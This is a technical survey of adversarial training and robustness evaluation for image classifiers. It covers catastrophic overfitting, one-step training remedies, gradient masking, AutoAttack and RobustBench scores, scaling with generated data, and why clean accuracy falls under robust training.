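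Other accounts focus on what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network responds to a planted pattern instead of the image's content. This idea is close to label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several categories share. These accounts may all describe the same event, and the experiments don't establish which change comes first.

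### Remedies, and where they hold

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. This helped considerably, giving FGSM from zero 38.9% robust accuracy, but that was still well below the 46.1% of their best random-start network.

Training can still collapse with a random start. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it worked with steps of up to about 10/255 and collapsed with steps above 11/255. The number of epochs and the learning rate schedule also matter.

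GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), keeps the loss close to linear by adding a penalty to it:

1 − cos(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y))

Here η is a random point in the perturbation set, and cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The penalty is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The penalty contains gradients, so minimizing it requires differentiating twice, which is slow.

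N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues (2022), adds almost no computation. It draws the starting noise from a range wider than the perturbation budget and does not clip the result after the step, so the training images vary more and may lie outside the perturbation set.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods with the same networks, schedule and data. Besides CIFAR-10 they used two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 with 100 categories and Tiny-ImageNet with 200. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs, and the CIFAR-10 training time:

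| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 min |
| Free | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 min |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 min |
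| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 min |

For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images, so the FGSM row shows the network before any collapse. Random-start FGSM was unreliable on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM. GradAlign was about as robust as N-FGSM but took almost three times as long, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than PGD. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, was the most robust one-step method on the two harder datasets and within 0.1 points of the best on CIFAR-10.

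A method that works at 8/255 on these datasets can fail at the same budget on others. Teymourian and colleagues also trained networks on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures. N-FGSM reached only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack there, and a search for better settings found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM reached 15.5%.

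Other remedies adapt the step size. Huang and colleagues give each training image its own step, which shrinks as the image's average gradient grows. In one test the average step was 10.8/255, larger than the fixed 8/255 it replaced, yet the network did not collapse. The method therefore protects the difficult images without weakening the attack on the rest. They report that the method reduced catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at several budgets.

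SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses one step limit for the whole batch and calculates it from the curvature of the loss:

α* = α₀ / (1 − v), but at most 2ε

The quantity v is the slope of the loss after the attack step divided by the slope before it, averaged over recent batches. If the loss is linear, the slope doesn't change, so v is 1 and the attack uses the largest step. With α₀ = 0.02, a slope that falls by half gives a step of 0.04, or about 10/255. If the slope reverses completely, v is −1 and the step shrinks to 0.01, or about 2.6/255, because the attack has jumped over a peak. The second slope comes from the backward pass that updates the parameters anyway, so calculating v adds almost no computation. Each pixel value then gets a random step between zero and α*.

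At 8/255, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST and 18.6% on the ImageNet subset with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, it used the largest step for almost all of training, which suggests that this standard test is too easy to show whether a method can adapt.

Pan undoes the collapse when it occurs. After each epoch, he tests the network with ten steps of PGD on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, he replaces the weights with their running average. He combines this reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four runs with it. Those four runs averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with PGD training, and took about half the computation.

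The reset can fail if it triggers even slightly late. In one run, a limit of 8 points led to 50.6% robust accuracy, but a limit of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the network ended at 7.9%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM, whose averaged weights lose their robustness too. Pan acknowledges that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

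### What do extra attack steps add?

The benchmark comparison is fairly clean if the PGD network also uses averaged weights, as the one-step networks do. PGD then beats LIET by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, and loses by 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, but takes roughly two and a half to three times as long to train. Averaging the weights improves PGD by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 with almost no extra computation, a far larger gain than choosing one of these attacks over the other.

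LIET matches PGD's robustness partly by giving up clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LIET labelled 50.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.6% for the PGD network with averaged weights. On Tiny-ImageNet the gap was 3.3 points. Pan worked on LIET, the benchmark and the reset method, so similar results from other groups would strengthen the case for one-step training.

Training against a stronger attack than ordinary PGD, as BETA does, takes much more computation and brings only small gains at the best checkpoint. Using a weaker attack early in training can even help.

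PGD with around ten steps and averaged weights is still the safer choice for a final network, especially on an unfamiliar dataset where nobody knows whether a one-step method will collapse. Research papers, including *Robust Alignment*, still use it. One-step training makes more sense for training many networks, or when there isn't enough compute for PGD. It needs regular checks with at least ten PGD steps on held-out images, and its total training time should include the time spent on tuning. Pan's method, for example, fell to 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight that had worked well on CIFAR-10.

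### Fine-tuning a trained network

Adversarial fine-tuning saves computation by starting from a network already trained on unaltered images. Suppose ordinary training takes 90 epochs and adversarial fine-tuning takes 10. With a seven-step attack, each adversarial epoch takes as much computation as eight ordinary ones, so the total is equivalent to 170 ordinary epochs, compared with 800 for 100 epochs of adversarial training. If the pretrained network can be downloaded, the remaining computation is equivalent to only 80 ordinary epochs.

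Large networks also need a lot of memory during training. LoRA, a common way to reduce it, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that LoRA loses robustness and proposed an alternative called SAFT. SAFT first runs adversarial training for one epoch and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then updates only the 5% of main-layer weights with the largest totals.

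They tested this on a vision transformer with 85 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Fine-tuning method | Parameters trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.6 GiB | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.1 GiB | 7.1 hours |
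| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.6 GiB | 4.8 hours |

SAFT matched the robustness of full fine-tuning with 15% less memory, but it saved almost no time because the attack still runs all its steps and the backward pass still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. On two other transformers, SAFT was 2 to 3 points less robust than full fine-tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet, the difference was only 0.6 points, while LoRA reached just 4.9%, compared with 14.9% for full fine-tuning.

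Accuracy under attack depends heavily on which weights are trained. Training a random 5% of them gave 11.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 44.4% for SAFT's selection. Selecting weights by their gradients on clean images gave 25.4%, so the weights that matter for robustness partly differ from those that matter for ordinary accuracy.

Pretraining and size did not make these transformers especially robust. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.7%, from full fine-tuning with a different training loss. The much smaller network in Pan and Yao's benchmark reached 50.5% after PGD training from scratch with averaged weights. The training recipes differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

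## How robust are the trained models, and how is that measured?

The AutoAttack scores of these fine-tuned networks are upper bounds on their true robust accuracy, as are all scores measured by attack. Adding another attack can lower them but never raise them. Suppose each of two attacks fools 50 images out of 100, and together they fool 60. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is at most 40%.

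Measured robustness changes little if an attack misses a few images. The large errors have come from defences that stop an attack from finding adversarial examples but do not remove them.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to suit each one, and these broke six of the seven completely and one partly:

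| Defence | What it does | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
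| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that produce unusual values inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones that a generative model considers likely | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one that a generator can produce | MNIST | 55% |

Some of these defences were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but the figures are for the defence alone.

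To see how masking works, suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.53 doesn't change what the network sees, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But raising it to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, which may be enough to fool the network. The attacker can get around this by rounding as usual when computing the loss, but treating the rounded value as equal to the original when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against defences that make random changes, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

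An adaptive attack is designed around the weak points of a particular defence. Designing one takes skill, but some signs of gradient masking are easy to check. One sign is that one-step attacks work better than multi-step ones, or transfer attacks better than white-box ones. Another is that random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Accuracy that stays above zero with an unlimited perturbation budget is also a sign, because the attacker could then replace the whole image.

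The two defences without masking both used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255, in line with their own measurements. The other, cascade adversarial training, kept 15% at about half that budget. This was good early evidence that PGD training removes adversarial examples instead of hiding them.

### AutoAttack

Scores from adaptive attacks are hard to compare because each defence faces a different test. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a common one, with settings that stay the same for every network. It consists of four attacks:

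1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD on the rescaled score difference described earlier, run once for each of several wrong labels.
3. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. At each step it treats the decision boundary as flat, moves to it, and pulls back towards the original image. It succeeds if the perturbation fits the budget.
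4. Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks fools the network. Croce and colleagues demonstrate the first two kinds of attack on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using a network by Carmon and colleagues that labels 46 of them correctly. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy fools the network on 19 of those 46. Auto-PGD on the rescaled difference fools it on one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 correct, or 52% of the 50 images. A plain PGD attack from another software library left 58% correct.

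RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. A fixed test can't cover every kind of defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which networks can enter. A network must generally have non-zero input gradients, give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop at inference. They argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

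RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for perturbations of up to 8/255 contains 98 defended networks and one undefended network. The original network of Mądry and colleagues is 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%, which is 1.8 percentage points lower than they measured with 20-step PGD. Four published defences have a robust accuracy below 2%.

### When AutoAttack is too weak

Even networks that meet the entry rules can get an inflated score. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, modifies a trained network so that values close to their average are replaced by the average. This blocks small changes inside the network, but it also flattens the loss and can hide useful gradients. Adaptive attacks with BPDA later lowered its CIFAR-10 scores, and RobustBench now lists lower figures on the other datasets too:

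| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Unmodified network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The improvement disappears in all four cases. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the first of these networks as the most robust on CIFAR-10 because it compares networks only by their AutoAttack scores.

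A more recent claim depends even more on the choice of attack. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, half the time by sampling from its own probabilities and half the time completely at random, and gets a reward if the label is correct. Their main result is a rise in CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% without any adversarial training.

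| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD examples made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The ordinary network does better under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, which suggests that the tests used different budgets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Within rows, the advantage of the network trained with reinforcement learning almost vanishes outside the first test. To explain this, Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive PGD steps. It was about 0.8 on the ordinary network, where the steps pointed in similar directions, and about −0.2 on the network trained with reinforcement learning, where they tended to undo each other. They acknowledge that the adversarial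 examples still exist.

The stronger claim is for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training, which kept 36.3% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. Part of this gain seems real, since it also appears under Square Attack (32.4% against 19.6%). But the combined network still shows a sign of gradient masking, because it kept 46.9% accuracy on PGD examples computed from its own gradients and only 22.6% on examples made for the other adversarially trained network. The comparison also favours reinforcement learning, because those networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100. An adaptive attack on the combined network would better test how much robustness it has gained.

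### The best current scores

The highest score in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking is 73.71%, for a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). For ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the highest is 59.68%. The ranking's newest entries date from 2024, and it omits two better results.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The paper describes this as an improvement of 3.9 points over an earlier record of 71.07%, but the gain over Bartoldson's network is 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, it reports 44.07%, compared with 42.66% for the best network in the ranking.

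*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a training method called AdvXL. The best scores known in late 2026 are therefore about 75% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet. Both models' clean accuracy is still well above their robust accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

Some of the progress since 2017 came from stopping training earlier. An ordinary network can usually train long after it fits its training images without getting much worse on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that in adversarial training, by contrast, robust accuracy on test images peaks, often shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls while the adversarial loss on training images continues to improve. They found this robust overfitting on four datasets, including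 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the comparison with BETA described earlier, it lowered the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy by 4.1 points.

The usual remedy is early stopping. One common version, as Wu and colleagues describe it, sets aside 1,024 training images and attacks them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on these images becomes the final network. Choosing it on test images instead would bias the reported score upwards.

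Rice and colleagues tried other remedies, such as stronger penalties on large weights and more varied training images, but none on its own did clearly better than early stopping. They argued that early stopping could match almost all the gains that newer training methods had claimed over PGD. RobustBench gives this some support, since their PGD-trained network scores 53.42%, slightly above the 53.08% of TRADES, a leading method from 2019 with a modified loss. But their network is also twice as wide as the TRADES network, so early stopping may not explain the whole result. Rice and colleagues had originally reported 58% for their network, so AutoAttack lowered a published figure here too.

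### Why robust learning needs more data

Robust overfitting suggests that the training set is too small for the task. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that training a robust classifier can require far more examples than training an accurate one, even in a very simple problem with two classes, where each input is a list of d numbers. In one version, every number is +1 plus random noise for the first class and −1 plus random noise for the second.

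Suppose d is 10,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker may change each number by 0.25. A linear classifier can take its weights from a single training example, with the signs reversed if the example comes from the second class. Each weight is then the correct value, 1, plus a lot of noise.

On a clean input, the noise in the weights mostly cancels. The margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier makes roughly one error in 20,000 inputs. Under attack, the noise no longer cancels. As in the linear case earlier, the attacker lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.25 and 10,000 weights whose average absolute value is about 4.1, the margin falls by about 10,200. This is close to the average clean margin, so the classifier is wrong about half the time.

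Averaging 25 training examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1, and the average absolute weight falls to about 1.17. The attacker can now lower the margin by only about 2,900, leaving a margin of about 7,100. This is about ten times the remaining random variation, so errors almost disappear even under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a better learning method can't avoid this. In their setting, as *Robust Alignment* summarises it, one example is enough for high clean accuracy even if the noise grows with the fourth root of d. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Real images don't follow this model, so it can't predict how many photographs a network needs, but it shows how a training set large enough for clean accuracy can be much too small for robustness.

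### Unlabelled and generated images

The extra examples don't need human labels. In the case above, the classifier built from one example is almost always right on clean inputs, so it can label new inputs itself. Averaging 25 examples labeled this way gives practically the same robustness as averaging 25 with correct labels.

Carmon and colleagues applied this idea in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 additional photographs, and ran robust training on both sets. Their network scores 59.53% on RobustBench. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of additional photographs more clearly, because RobustBench lists two of its networks with the same architecture. The one trained without extra photographs scores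 57.14%, and the one trained with them scores 65.87%.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) replaced the extra photographs with 100 million generated images, and a network of the same architecture reached 66.10%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) used a better image generator and reached 70.69% with the same architecture and only 50 million images. The quality of the images therefore probably matters more than their number at this scale, although the training recipes also differed.

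Generated images help even when the generator has learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the network. They can't contain facts about the world that those photographs lack. They help because they add plausible new images that fall between the existing ones, and because a network can't easily memorise 50 million images.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect directly by changing the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training the same:

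| Share of generated images | Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 73.6% |

Training on generated images alone was nearly 17 points better than training on real images alone. Wu and colleagues also used the final checkpoint without early stopping, which would have been a poor choice if they had trained only on the real images.

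### Larger networks and longer training

Larger networks benefit more from this supply of images. In the 2021 work by Gowal and colleagues, three networks trained with 100 million generated images scored 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, from smallest to largest. Wu and colleagues varied size and training time separately and found that increasing either one helped. Their smaller vision transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

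The main steps on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 44.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.5% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | None | 53.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Unlabelled photographs | 65.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 66.1% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 70.7% |
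| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million generated | 75.0% |

Extra data mattered much less on ImageNet at first. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench used no extra data. ImageNet scores rose from 29.22% for a standard network in 2019 to nearly 60%, mostly through newer architectures and better training recipes.

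For AdvXL, Wang, Li and colleagues then trained a transformer with a billion parameters, five times as many as the largest earlier robust networks, on more than a billion images from the web. These images had captions instead of category labels, so a separate language network turned each caption into a target for the image network. AdvXL beat the previous record by 11.4 points, but it used both a larger network and more data, so the gain can't be credited to either alone.

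AdvXL could train on that scale because most of its training uses small images and a one-step attack. A much shorter second stage uses full-size images and three steps of PGD. In a test on a smaller network, using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved that stage's computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Using one step in the second stage as well lowered it to 50.6%. As with the training schedules discussed earlier, the stronger attack mattered most towards the end of training.

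### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of different sizes on generated data of varying amount and quality, and fitted curves to the results. These curves, the first scaling laws for adversarial training, showed that earlier record-holders had divided their computation inefficiently between network size and data. With a better balance, the group's best network reached about 74%, a gain of three points.

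According to the same curves, robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that far exceeding their own score through scale alone would be impractical. This forecast extends well beyond the networks they trained, and a new architecture or training method could follow a different curve. So far, Wu and colleagues' result fits the forecast of slow progress, since a different architecture and much longer training added only 1.3 points.

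Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and they estimate that people would score only about 90% on the full set. The network gets 26 of every 100 images wrong. If people are right on every image that the network gets right, they misread about 10 of those 26. In these cases the attack had changed what the image appeared to show, so the original label was no longer correct. A budget of 8/255 is hard to notice on a clear photograph, but it can be enough to make one animal look like another in a blurred image of 32 by 32 pixels.

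This undermines the test, because a fair perturbation set should contain no change that alters the correct answer. On images where the correct answer does change, a network that keeps the original label is robust in the formal sense but disagrees with what people see. The human estimate is only a rough guide to the highest meaningful score, because it comes from a small study and the attacks were designed to fool a network.

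Despite the similar ceilings, robust networks don't necessarily categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion from a study of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 others from RobustBench.

### Other norms, budgets and kinds of damage

All these scores apply to one norm and one budget. Robustness can disappear quickly beyond the training budget, as it did for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

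A network trained against attacks under one norm is only partly robust to attacks under others. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their largest network against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. It kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.4% under ℓ2 and 46.7% under ℓ1. With colour values on a 0-to-1 scale, the ℓ2 budget of 2 was enough to change four values from one extreme to the other. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so its budget of 75 allows the same change to 75 values. Training against small changes spread over the whole image gives less protection against large changes in a few places. Still, the ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores were about 14 and 13 points higher than those of any earlier ℓ∞-trained network, so scale improved robustness to attacks not used in training.

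Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on images degraded by natural effects such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three ℓ∞-trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, which changes many pixels by far more than 8/255.

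On CIFAR-10 images damaged in many ways, including by noise and blur, one of the stronger ℓ∞-trained networks averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, an ordinary network did better, averaging 39.5% compared with 36.1% for an ℓ∞-trained network, even though the ℓ∞-trained network was larger.

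## Why does clean accuracy usually fall?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary, undamaged images as well. For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a smaller network with several ℓ∞ budgets and found that the loss grew with the budget:

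| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The definition of robust error doesn't require clean accuracy to fall. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one. Training could in principle reduce boundary error and leave clean error unchanged.

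Sometimes clean accuracy doesn't fall. On MNIST, Tsipras's group measured 99.4% after adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 and 99.3% after ordinary training, although larger budgets did lower it. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against rotations and small shifts instead of pixel changes, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Researchers disagree about why training against pixel changes hurts clean accuracy so much more, and about whether the loss is avoidable.

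### A conflict built into the data

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

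An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is now wrong 99.9% of the time. No other combination of the weak features would help, because they now have the same distribution as features from the other class. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which would take a change of more than 1, but that feature matches the label only with probability p.

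To see what robustness costs, let B be the probability that a classifier follows the strong feature when the weak ones point the other way. Let A be the probability that it goes against both when they agree. On clean data the weak features come from the right class, so the classifier errs if it follows a wrong strong feature or rejects two correct signals:

clean error = (1 − p)B + pA

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. The classifier is right if it follows a correct strong feature or rejects two wrong signals:

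robust accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A

Since p is at least one half, the robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. A classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, this is 19δ:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The last row gives the results for a classifier that uses only the strong feature. Adversarial training of a linear classifier produces the same classifier. As in the earlier linear case, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight w on a weak feature adds 0.03w to the average margin, but the attack subtracts 0.06w, so the best weight is zero. Clean accuracy falls because the weak features that training discards contain real information about the label.

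Tsipras's group found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training put weight only on pixels strongly correlated with the label, and the sum of absolute weights fell from 41.1 to 13.7. Ordinary training on a few of the most strongly correlated pixels made the classifiers even more robust. This supports the mechanism, but a linear classifier of digits is much simpler than a deep network that labels photographs.

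### Useful features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the same kind of weak signal in photographs. It defines a feature as any number computed from the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an allowed perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation.

In one experiment, researchers chose a new label at random for each CIFAR-10 training image and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that label. They stored the image under the new label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". To a person, most of the dataset looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these images labelled 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for random guessing.

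The perturbations might have carried faint traces of visible features, and Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this objection by assigning new labels according to a fixed rule, which might relabel every dog as a cat. Visible features then consistently correspond to the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would fail the ordinary test. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy on that test, which is strong evidence that photographs contain non-robust features with real information about the category.

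Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove those features from the training images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had good clean accuracy and some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the images, the newly trained network again had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

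These experiments show what adversarial training may have to give up, but they don't show that the loss is unavoidable, because robust features might carry the same information. Ilyas's group describes data that has useful non-robust features but on which a classifier could still be perfectly accurate and robust. Some adversarial examples also do not come from such features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful about ordinary images.

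### Too little data

Robust training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for linear regression. When data are scarce, many solutions fit the training examples, and adding correct examples can make training produce a worse solution.

Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of three input values with weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, changes the smallest-norm solution to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is off by 0.5.

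The effect on new inputs depends on how they vary. If the first input value has a mean square of 1, the second has a mean square of 10, and the two are uncorrelated, the extra example, though correct, raises the mean squared error from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. Adding another example, (1, −1, 0) with output 1, would determine all three weights exactly and remove the error.

Adversarial training requires a network's prediction to stay the same when each training image is changed slightly. With few images, the network may meet this requirement but learn broader patterns less well. The loss of clean accuracy should shrink when there are enough images for the network to meet the requirement and learn those patterns too.

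Raghunathan's group found such a decline on CIFAR-10 as they enlarged the labelled training set. They also trained with the 500,000 extra photographs that Carmon and colleagues had used:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, extra photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

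The fairest comparison is between networks trained on the same photographs. In that comparison, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when the training set grew elevenfold. Lack of data therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the loss, but more than half of it remained.

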